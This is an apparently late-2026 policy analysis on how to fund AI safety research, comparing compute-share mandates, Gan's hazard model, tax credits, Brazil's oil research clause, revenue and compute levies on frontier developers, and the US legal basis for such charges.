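Suppose a team trains a model to detect its own mistakes. The training makes the model safer, because it catches more errors before they do damage, and more capable, because it solves more math problems. An auditor would need deep expertise to classify the project as safety or capabilities research and could still get it wrong, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it counts as safety.

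Lifland and colleagues avoid the argument with a simpler test for the auditor. Computing power would count toward the safety minimum only if the developer published all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. The developer could still run the experiment on spotting mistakes, but its rivals would get the method. To keep an advance to itself, it would have to use the 5 percent outside the two minimums. Outside researchers could also read what the developer published and point out flagrant abuse.

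Publication also addresses one of the main objections to letting companies do the research themselves, that secret findings help nobody else. It works less well against a developer that has fallen behind, which might be glad to publish capability research that hurts the leader more than itself, as companies sometimes do when they release models for anyone to download. Chinese developers could also read the results, which could undermine Lifland and colleagues' hope that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too by leaving them less to copy.

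The exceptions are another weak point. A paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help attackers, so the developer should be able to withhold parts of it. But if the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish, it can withhold its best capability work on the same grounds. To prevent this, the auditor would have to judge the content of the research after all, though for far fewer projects.

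Requiring developers to publish their safety work does not ensure that the work is good. A developer could meet its spending quota by running the same safety test many times and publishing the logs. Reviewers would notice, but the rule as described requires only that the work be public.

### A share that starts at a capability threshold

Some proposals would impose a share only once models become more dangerous. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) asks developers to commit 25 percent of their computing power to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch index, and more after that. The pseudonymous author puts the strongest public model at 169 and cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top human experts.

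The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The threshold is based on comparing the worst AI-assisted attack so far, which by ptd's account did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, with the worst nuclear accident, which did $700 billion. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, a rise of 36 points multiplies it by about 147, which would raise the damage from such an attack to roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. ptd acknowledges that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also weak, because most nuclear safety spending buys concrete, pumps and backup power of known designs, while AI developers would be paying for research into methods that may not exist yet.

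ptd regards 25 percent as too little by that stage but easier to win than a near-ban on capability research, and useful as a precedent. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from a Washington think tank, also waits for a threshold but then relies on incentives. Once automated AI research passed a set level of risk, the government would encourage developers to move resources to customers and new applications, or to research on safety and on society's ability to withstand AI-related harm. A developer could respond by selling more AI services and doing no extra safety research at all.

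### Taking the computing power from customers or from capability research

A developer required to do more safety research must take the computing power from other uses. Gan models a developer that initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Without intervention, the developer takes 18 months to get from a model that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts, and in the main scenario there is a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI during that time.

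Capability research speeds up with the square root of the computing power it gets, and it also speeds up tenfold over the period because better models are better researchers. Halving its share delays the finish by 4.1 months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)]

where *s* is the safety share. The first half is what the developer learns without dedicated computing power, for example by watching how its models behave in use. The second half depends on the share, with diminishing returns. The danger at any moment is

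(state risk + step risk) × e^(−*S*)

State risk grows the longer a model of a given ability exists, because the model has more chances to cause harm. Step risk comes from each advance in ability, however long the advance takes. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

At the starting share of 5 percent, safety knowledge (*S*) grows fast enough to halve the danger every eight months, relative to what it would be without that knowledge. At 25 percent, it halves the danger every five months, so a fivefold increase in the share speeds up learning by only about 60 percent.

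Gan's regulator minimizes the hazard within two limits. Customers must not lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

Shifting computing power to safety work slows the schedule of capability advances if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. A slower schedule gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance but also prolongs exposure to state risk. In the main scenario the benefit of the extra time outweighs the added exposure, and a unit of safety computing removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

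But delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that would become available once capability research had finished. The harm from waiting for chips depends on how many of them customers could use.

| Share of chips customers can use after the finish | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, taking chips from customers | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, taking chips from capability research | Better source |
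|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources break even when customers can use 63.5 percent. Gan's threshold depends on how much of their services the regulator lets customers lose. If they lose more than about 30 percent, capability research becomes the better source in both cases, because customers have so little computing power left that each further cut hurts them a lot. Capability research is also the better source in both cases when it starts with more than 64 percent of the chips.

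Anthropic may already be past that point. At most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. Gan concludes that such a company should take computing power for extra safety work from capability research. But the 73 percent includes computing for free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

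The AI Futures minimums would take nearly all the computing power away from capability research, much more than Gan's limits allow. If a developer in the model cut its capability research from 50 percent to 5 percent for the whole period, it would finish after about 33 months, 15 months late. Lifland and colleagues want a long delay, while Gan's regulator treats any delay over 12 months as handing the lead to a rival.

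### From 75 to 51 percent

If the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent for the whole period and takes the extra computing power from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls further if customers make the same total sacrifice earlier. The best such rule Gan finds starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and cuts the share in stages, back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

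In Gan's model, early research is worth more because it reduces all the danger still to come, and because chips are worth less to customers while there are fewer of them and the models are weaker. ptd's share would instead rise with capability. That could still be right if research on today's models reveals little about much stronger ones. Safety research in the model would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before later research could be worth more than early research.

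Gan says that the percentages are not estimates. The 75 percent is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research, the 0.086 in the formula, to fit another of the group's judgments, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model is therefore built on the assumption that safety research works well. The fall from 25 to 14 percent does not confirm the first result, because Gan scales the pause judgment to match, and the cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases.

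Other assumptions matter as much. The analysis assumes that the danger ends when the most capable AI model is finished, perhaps because an AI model that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, a constant safety share that stays within the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent. The analysis also assumes a single developer and represents its rival only as a deadline.

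Gan also assumes that the regulator can see what every chip is doing and that the developer has no aims of its own, so no company in the model mislabels its work. In a version of the model where safety work also advances capability, a regulator that fixes the shares in advance does up to 5.9 percentage points worse than one that knew how safety research would turn out. The regulator would avoid all of this loss if it knew about the overlap beforehand, but none of it if it knew only that safety research was unproductive. A regulator that can afford only one kind of measurement should therefore measure how much safety projects speed up capability research.

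### Tax credits and recycled penalties

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose using the tax system to encourage safety research without requiring developers to spend a set amount. According to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, they would redirect existing research tax credits toward AI safety, give consumers a credit for buying safe AI, and impose rising tax penalties on companies that break the rules. The penalties would fund "public safety research initiatives", a phrase that could cover research on public safety in general as well as AI safety.

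The consumer credit is modeled on tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) describes a credit that buyers could claim only for products with a safety certificate, so developers would seek certification to win customers. The credit would probably do more for reliability and data protection than for research into catastrophic risks, which buyers cannot see in a product.

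A research credit has to be large to change a developer's decision. In an earlier example, a developer skipped $10 million of safety work because it would gain only $5 million from doing it. A 25 percent credit would cut the cost to $7.5 million, which is still more than the developer would gain. The developer would do the work only if the credit were above 50 percent.

Under a tax credit, the government also pays for work that would have happened anyway. If a 20 percent credit leads a developer to raise its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million, the government gives up $22 million to get $10 million of extra research. It could limit the credit to spending above a past level, much as the existing US research credit does, and would then give up $2 million. But a developer gets nothing from an ordinary credit until it owes tax, and several leading developers have been losing money.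 A refundable credit, which the government pays in cash, would reach them sooner.

Penalties are a poor source of steady research funding because they raise nothing if every company complies. They work better as a way to enforce a compulsory share. A developer that owed $1 billion of safety work and did $800 million could pay the remaining $200 million, plus a surcharge, into a research fund. Without the surcharge, it could treat the payment as another way to comply, which might be acceptable if the fund spent the money well.

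### Brazil's research clause for oil companies

Brazil has included a research clause in its contracts with oil companies since 1998. When a field is productive or profitable enough to owe the state an extra charge, the company must also spend 1 percent of the field's gross revenue on research and development. Under the standard concession contracts, the company can spend up to half of that on its own research and must spend the rest at universities and institutes accredited by the oil regulator, ANP.

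The clause produced several billion reais a year in the early 2020s, most of it from the state-controlled company Petrobras. Revenue is easy to verify, because the government already measures each field's output to collect royalties. Because the clause applies only to large fields, it spares small producers, much as a revenue threshold would spare small AI developers.

Brazil's rule took time to work. ANP did not issue detailed rules on what counted as research, and which institutions qualified, until 2005. Universities also lacked the laboratories to absorb so much money, so Petrobras spent much of it in the early years building and equipping them. A rule that suddenly sent hundreds of millions of dollars to university safety research would face a similar shortage of experienced supervisors and access to advanced models.

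Brazil's experience gives less reason to think that a spending requirement makes companies do more of their own research. Petrobras had run a large research center since the 1960s and could probably meet much of the internal half of its required spending with projects it would have funded anyway. The half spent outside the company is more likely to have added research, because a company with its own laboratories has less reason to fund university work on that scale.

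Oil companies also want better drilling technology, so Brazil was requiring more of the research they already valued. AI developers may see less benefit in research that delays a release. If Anthropic had owed 1 percent of its revenue on the same terms, it would have paid outside institutions about $167 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than sixteen times what the industry's voluntary AI Safety Fund announced in 2023.

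### Relabeling existing work

The main objection to any required share is that developers will meet it by relabeling work they already do. A developer might use 5 percent of its computing power for alignment and interpretability, 4 percent for filters that block misuse, and 16 percent for training its models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the law counts all three, the developer can meet a 25 percent minimum without changing anything. OpenAI's pledge shows how much a broad definition can include, since by the company's account, computing power it had announced for one research problem came to cover safety work of every kind.

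Companies do respond to such rules by relabeling other spending. China cuts the corporate tax rate for firms that spend more than a set share of their sales on research. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu found that firms clustered just above the required share and that administrative expenses dropped abruptly there, which suggests that firms had reported office costs as research. They estimated that relabeling accounted for about 24 percent of reported research spending. Most of the reported research was therefore real, so the risk of relabeling justifies auditing developers and expecting less safety spending than the required share, but not abandoning the requirement.

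AI developers could find it easier to relabel other spending as safety research than the Chinese firms found it to relabel theirs as research. An office lease is plainly not research, but a safety experiment and a capability experiment can use the same code on the same chips. But a regulator would have only a handful of developers to watch, so it could examine each one closely.

A strict definition of capability research would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in a longer version of their November proposal, include any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let capability research through. They want a definition that still holds when companies change or redescribe their activities to get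 around it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be simplest, but it would leave developers no way to use their remaining chips for safety.

A strict rule about what counts toward a safety minimum would exclude some safety research that also has commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research and also made chatbots good enough to sell. If similar work didn't count in future, developers would have less reason to do it, even when it was the best available way to make a model safer. A publication requirement would work better for such projects, since developers could count them as long as they shared them.

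Dean and Larsen propose that each developer log every job on its chips, classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked them. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had not classified as capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If a tenth of the computing power for these supposedly non-capability projects were really used for capability research, the 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. At 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent per report, but a company that continued misclassifying projects at that rate for a year would almost certainly have one drawn. Readers would still have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

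Dean and Larsen accept that a determined developer could cheat this basic system. Their greatest worries include misclassified capability work and computing power outside the company's own log, such as when a developer pays another firm to run its experiments. They think further safeguards could limit an audit's error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, an auditor could not reliably tell a developer that gave 11 percent to safety from one that gave 5. A minimum of 25 percent would leave more room for error, though a developer could still fall several points short undetected.

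Requiring developers to spend part of the share outside the company, as Brazil does, makes relabeling much harder. A developer cannot pass off its own product work as computing time that a university used, and the university can confirm what it received. If a fifth of a 25 percent share had to go to outside researchers, they would get 5 percent of the developer's computing power, worth about $278 million at Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026. The developer might still choose friendly laboratories or projects that help its products, which is a reason to let an independent body allocate the outside portion.

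## Estimating what a levy would raise

A levy's yield is the money that reaches the research fund in a year:

yield = *r* × *B* − *A* − *R* − *C*

The levy's rate is *r*, and its base, *B*, is the amount the rate applies to, such as a year's AI revenue. *A* is the money lost to avoidance, when companies sell as much AI as before but report less of it, legally or not. *R* is the money lost to reduced activity, for example when customers buy less because prices have risen. *C* is the cost of collecting the levy.

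A 1 percent levy on a base of $100 billion would raise $1 billion if nobody changed their behavior. If companies escaped the levy on 8 percent of the base, customers bought 2 percent less and collection cost $10 million, the levy would yield $890 million ($1,000 million − $80 million − $20 million − $10 million).

Company accounts give a fair idea of *B*, and a tax authority can work out *C* from the staff it needs. *A* and *R* are guesses, because no government appears to have run a levy like this one.

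### Revenue and spending in late 2026

Actual revenue is a company's sales over a completed period. Annualized revenue scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so it is much higher than actual revenue when sales are growing fast. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, its actual revenue for the year will be about $50 billion.

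OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its revenue figures come from what it tells investors and reporters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (DoNews, 2026) reports that revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter. Together these figures imply about $22 billion for the first nine months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had held at about $50 billion for two months. At that pace OpenAI will take in about $35 billion in 2026.

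Annualized figures can mislead a budget office. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The November figure was $50 billion, a drop that Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes partly to different accounting. A government planning a 1 percent levy with the first $500 million exempt would have expected $695 million a year from OpenAI based on the September figure and $495 million based on the November one.

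The two companies also count sales differently. Josh You and Lynette Bye point out in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that when customers buy tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI books only its own cut, while Anthropic books the full price. Suppose a customer spends $100 and the cloud company passes on $60. Under a 1% levy, Anthropic would owe $1 and OpenAI 60 cents on the same sale, and Anthropic could cut its bill by changing its accounting. The law should therefore define revenue as what the customer pays.

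Spending on computing power is similar in size. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The largest technology companies' capital spending, mostly on data centers and chips, is many times larger. It came to $156.1 billion in the first quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the AI part at nearly $700 billion for 2026.

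| Base | Actual | Full-year pace, plan or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $33.2 billion (January–September 2026) | $68 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $22 billion (January–September 2026) | $50 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | almost $19 billion (January–September 2026) | almost $40 billion |
| OpenAI's computing | about $17 billion (2025) | $50 billion |
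| Large technology companies' capital spending | $156.1 billion (January–March 2026) | almost $700 billion |

### One percent of AI revenue

Suppose each large frontier developer owes 1 percent of its AI revenue above $500 million a year. A developer with $600 million of AI revenue would owe $1 million, and one with $50 billion would owe $495 million. Splitting a company in two to claim a second exemption would save only $5 million a year, which would hardly justify the legal costs.

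Anthropic and OpenAI would pay most of the levy. Google, Meta and SpaceX also train frontier models, but much of their AI revenue is included in their revenue from advertising and other products. SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic and Google, and the law should exempt that rent so the same money isn't charged twice. Smaller developers would add almost nothing. You and Bye estimate that every other specialist developer has revenue below $1 billion a year, so each would owe less than $5 million.

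The low case uses the two leaders' estimated actual revenue for 2026 and assumes that the other three companies bundle all their AI with other products and owe nothing. The middle case uses the leaders' late-2026 revenue pace and a guess that the other three sell $20 billion of AI separately. In the high case, the leaders reach $300 billion in revenue, which You and Bye treat as possible within a year of their August article, and the others reach $50 billion.

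| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $85 billion | $118 billion | $300 billion |
| Google, Meta and SpaceX | $0 | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Revenue above the exemptions | $84 billion | $135.5 billion | $347.5 billion |
| 1 percent of that | $840 million | $1,355 million | $3,475 million |
| Lost to avoidance and reduced activity | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Collection costs | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
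| Yield | $662 million | $1.21 billion | $3.29 billion |

The high yield is five times the low one, and most of the gap comes from revenue growth, which is hard to predict even a few months ahead. Nolan reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. OpenAI had two months of flat revenue in the fall.

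In the middle case, Anthropic accounts for half the yield and OpenAI for more than a third. If Anthropic's revenue halved and nobody else gained, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. Customers who left for OpenAI or Google would cost the fund little, because those companies would also pay the levy. The fund would lose more if customers switched to open-weight models they ran themselves, or if a price war reduced every company's revenue. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, which would have cost the fund $6 million.

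Revenue from an AI tax would be unsteady because the industry is young and two companies would pay most of the tax, although Faivre and Cen expect it to provide "a steady source of revenue" for oversight. So far, receipts would mostly have exceeded expectations. A 1 percent charge on Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $47 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $170 million in the third.

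### Lower and higher rates

The revenue lost to reduced activity and avoidance grows faster than the levy rate. Suppose developers pass the levy on in full and customers buy 2 percent less for every 1 percent rise in price. A 1 percent levy then shrinks the base by 2 percent, and a 5 percent levy by 10 percent. The revenue lost to reduced activity is about 2 × *r*² × *B*, so raising the rate fivefold multiplies that loss by 25. Avoidance also becomes more worthwhile at higher rates. The next table uses the middle case throughout. Its avoidance figures are guesses: 2 percent of the levy due at a rate of 0.1 percent, 8 percent at 1 percent and 20 percent at 5 percent.

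| Rate | Before losses | Avoidance | Reduced activity | Collection | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $136 million | $3 million | $0.3 million | $10 million | $123 million |
| 1% | $1,355 million | $108 million | $27 million | $10 million | $1.21 billion |
| 5% | $6,775 million | $1,355 million | $678 million | $10 million | $4.73 billion |

Raising the levy from 1 to 5 percent would bring in about four times as much money, so a government that wanted revenue above all would choose the higher rate.

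Payers that cannot pass the charge on could reduce their activity much more. The Cato Institute (2026) uses tax analyst Jared Walczak's model of a data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15 percent profit margin. A 3 percent charge on its revenue would cost $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit before tax. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 percent of that profit, the charge would take the rest. The example assumes that the data center absorbs the whole charge, which is unlikely while customers are short of computing power. The example is still a good reason to charge developers on their sales instead of charging data centers.

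### The same sum from computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI would together owe $1.17 billion in the middle case before losses. Their computing costs are about $90 billion a year, so a 1.3 percent charge on all of them would raise the same amount.

A charge on research and training alone needs a higher rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40. If that split holds for both companies, the base is $54 billion and the rate is 2.2 percent.

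The rate rises much further if the law covers only the final training run of each model. Final runs take up a minority of research computing at the two Chinese developers examined in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If final runs took up a fifth at Anthropic and OpenAI, the base would be about $11 billion and the rate 11 percent, or around 15 cents per 10^18 FLOP at the chip prices used earlier. Developers would then have a strong reason to label part of a final run as an experiment to avoid the levy.

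Epoch AI finds that computing costs are growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The Tax Policy Center objects that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, but developers have so far spent the savings on more training. The base may be easier to forecast than revenue, because developers sign contracts for computing power in advance. AP reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the next 12 months, more than its current annual rate of sales.

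A levy set as a percentage of computing costs would treat some developers unfairly, though. Anthropic pays significantly more for computing power under short-term deals than under long-term contracts, according to Nolan. A developer that paid twice as much as a rival for the same chips would owe twice as much, even if it did no more training.

Capital spending is the largest base. A charge of 0.2 percent on $700 billion would raise $1.4 billion before losses. Safety research would need far less money than the programs the Cato Institute has in mind when it calls the AI capital base "too small and too elastic" to raise significant revenue. A stronger objection is that the charge would fall largely on the wrong companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power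 at the end of 2025.

### Estimates from politicians and economists

Sponsors of AI taxes have been more specific about how they would spend the money than about how much they would raise. Senator Kelly turned his AI Horizon Fund plan into a bill in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), it would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise. The money would go to worker programs and unemployment benefits. Safety research is not a named use, though the bill's aim of "mitigating harms" from AI adoption might leave room for it.

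Representative Casar's bill would charge most developers 3 percent of AI revenue, raising about $4.1 billion in the middle case before losses. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested the same rate on revenue from model use, with the money "redistributed in some way". A third of the revenue from either tax would match what the model levy would raise.

Mark Cuban expects his tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens to raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. ranbeer's *Taxing the Machine* puts volume in late 2025 at around 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month, or 18 quadrillion a year. The tax on that volume would be $9 billion at the full 50 cents, so Cuban's figure is plausible for that period. But Epoch AI reports an estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing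 three- to fourfold a year. If usage kept pace, the tax owed a year later would be $27 billion to $36 billion, or 15 to 21 percent of the generative AI industry's revenue, which You and Bye cite as about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Customers would surely buy less if the tax took that much, so applying the tax rate to last year's token volume is a poor way to estimate what the tax would raise.

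Tom Steyer proposed a token tax during his campaign for governor of California. Barrientos's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token* describes a $2.4 billion fund for payments to workers, financed by a tax of a fraction of a cent per token. The fraction would have to be tiny, because even a hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens, 200 times Cuban's maximum. At Cuban's maximum of 50 cents per million, California would need to tax 4.8 quadrillion tokens to raise $2.4 billion, more than a quarter of the late-2025 volume. A single state could reach that total only over several years or after a great deal of growth.

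The most careful projection, in Iselin and Nunn's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), is that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion a year, or 3.3 percent, to federal revenue from existing taxes by 2030. They warn that the gain would be smaller if growth shifted income from wages to capital, which is taxed less. Congress could fund safety research on the scale of the model levy with about half a percent of that $216 billion and no new tax, but only after the growth occurred.

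The Tax Policy Center doubts that any AI tax would raise enough to change the path of the national debt. The model levy would not, since it would raise $1.21 billion, about 0.02 percent of federal revenue.

### When a budget sets the yield

An assessment like New York's raises no more than the budget it covers. Covering DIGIT's $10.4 million budget would take a rate of 0.009 percent on the $117 billion of revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI have above their exemptions. If AI revenue tripled, the 1 percent levy would raise about three times as much, while the assessment would still raise $10.4 million, at a third of the rate.

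A legislature could give a research program the same stable income by approving its budget several years at a time and recalculating the levy rate each year. It would then have to decide how much research the field can do.

### How quickly the field could use the money

The middle case would raise more than seven times the $160 million that a 2023 forum estimate gave for the whole field's pay, but that looks smaller beside what developers may spend themselves. If 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing goes to safety, as the company estimated for one week of 2026, and research takes 60 percent of its computing costs, Anthropic's safety computing alone would cost about $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

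The forum estimate works out at $400,000 a person, so $1.21 billion would pay for about 3,000 people. A fund could not find that many in a year. Suppose 1,000 people outside the large developers can already do this work well, and their number can grow by 30 percent a year without a drop in quality. If the fund pays only for people added since the start, it can use $120 million in the first year, $479 million in the third and $1.09 billion in the fifth. It could not spend the full $1.21 billion until the sixth year, or the third if growth were 60 percent a year. A 5 percent levy would pay for nearly 12,000 people, far more than would be available by those years at either growth rate.

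Supervision is probably the tightest limit. A beginner needs an experienced researcher to choose a tractable problem and notice when a result is an artifact, and each can do that for only a few people. Higher pay would attract good candidates from other fields, but they would still need time to learn. In the short run, it would also draw people from the developers' own safety teams, which would not increase the total number of safety researchers.

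The fund could spend faster by buying AI labor. Suppose an AI agent costs $5 an hour and a researcher can direct 20 of them for 2,000 hours a year. That adds $200,000 in spending per researcher, or $200 million for 1,000 researchers. If the price then falls to 50 cents an hour, the same work costs $20 million. The fund can keep spending $200 million only if each researcher can direct 200 agents, and nobody can read that much output. Cheaper AI labor therefore lets the fund buy more research per dollar, but it raises the amount the fund can spend well only where the agents' work is quick to check.

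Some safety work is easy to check. If an agent finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can confirm it by running the prompt again. It is much harder to check a claim that some pattern inside a model reveals what the model is trying to do. Using another AI system to check helps less than it would in most fields, because the research is partly meant to find out whether such systems can be trusted.

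The price could also stay high for a while, because Epoch AI reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A research fund would need only a tiny part of that capacity, but it would have to bid against everyone else for it.

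Gan's model suggests that early safety research is worth the most, but the field can absorb the least money at the start. A fund could ease this problem by first buying things that don't depend on new researchers, such as computing time for existing teams and shared testing tools, and by paying senior people to train others. The levy could also start low and rise as the field grows. A rate of 0.1 percent would raise $123 million in the middle case, about the cost of the first year's new researchers at 30 percent growth, and the legislature could schedule increases toward 1 percent over the next five years. If AI revenue tripled in that time, a final rate of about a third of a percent would raise as much as 1 percent would now.

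## Making the charge lawful and getting it enacted

In the United States, Congress could lawfully impose almost any of the cash levies described so far by statute, but getting the votes is harder than establishing the legal authority. The legal risk grows when a president or an agency acts alone, when developers must pay in shares, or when one state tries to charge companies that sell everywhere.

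### A tax or a fee

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and an agency can charge companies only as far as a statute allows. One general statute lets federal agencies charge for their services. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), after the Federal Communications Commission had billed cable companies 30 cents per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that an agency could charge a company for a benefit the company received, but not for work that served the public at large. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) uses the case to distinguish fees from taxes.

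On that reading, the government's AI testing center could perhaps bill a developer for testing its model, but not for a program of alignment grants, because the findings would benefit everyone. The public benefit used to justify a research levy is therefore also why the levy needs its own act of Congress. A president cannot easily impose one alone. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency law allowing the president to regulate imports did not allow him to impose tariffs.

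Once Congress has acted, it matters less whether the charge is labeled a tax or a fee. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989) the Court upheld charges on pipeline companies for a federal safety program and added that they would be valid even as taxes. The label still affects lawsuits, because a company must usually pay a federal tax before challenging it but can sometimes ask a court to block a fee in advance.

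An earmark can also affect which chamber of Congress a bill can start in. The Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives, but in *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990) the Court held that this rule does not cover a charge that pays for a particular program. A research levy with its own fund could probably start in the Senate.

### Letting an agency set the rate

A research levy with a fixed budget would need an agency to reset its rate regularly, as the FCC does for the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone service. The FCC divides the fund's expected costs for the next quarter by the contributing companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that fraction of its own revenue. If an AI fund expected to spend $60 million in a quarter and developers expected $30 billion of revenue, the rate would be 0.2 percent, and a developer with $17 billion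 would owe $34 million.

The phone companies' rate reached 25.2 percent in early 2022, and the advocacy group Consumers' Research sued, arguing that the contributions were taxes and that Congress had to set a numerical limit on them. A federal appeals court ruled for the group, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 6 votes to 3 in June 2025. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* confirms that Congress need only give an agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a clear policy and clear boundaries. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that requiring a numerical limit would produce absurd results, because courts would have to approve any statute with a cap, however high, and reject any statute without one, however tightly Congress had confined the agency in other ways.

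The communications law requires contributions that are "sufficient" for the subsidies. The majority read that word to mean that the FCC may collect no less and no more than the program needs. The upper limit was meaningful because Congress had also described who should benefit (rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals) and which services they should get.

A statute that required an agency to collect whatever was "sufficient" for AI safety research would be easier to challenge. Officials can count the households that qualify for a phone subsidy, but the amount of research worth funding has no clear limit. Congress could fix this by defining safety research, listing who may receive grants and capping the annual budget. A cap would also help if the Court's majority changed. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that the amount of the phone charge had varied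 dramatically and called the statute behind it a "blank check", according to SCOTUSblog.

The challengers also objected that a private nonprofit company helps calculate the rate. The U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted the arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can change its figures. It contrasted this with a 1936 case in which Congress let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. A nonprofit could therefore run a pooled fund for AI safety research under an agency's supervision, but an association of leading developers could not have the final say on what its members' rivals owe.

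One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, already uses the Court's word. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 to create federal safety rules for the most powerful models. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have a Commerce Department official collect fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of running a register of developers. Companies would pay if they had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, a different test from New York's and California's. Late payers would owe $10,000 a day. The fee is probably lawful, but it would pay for even less than New York's assessment does, and it would not fund safety research.

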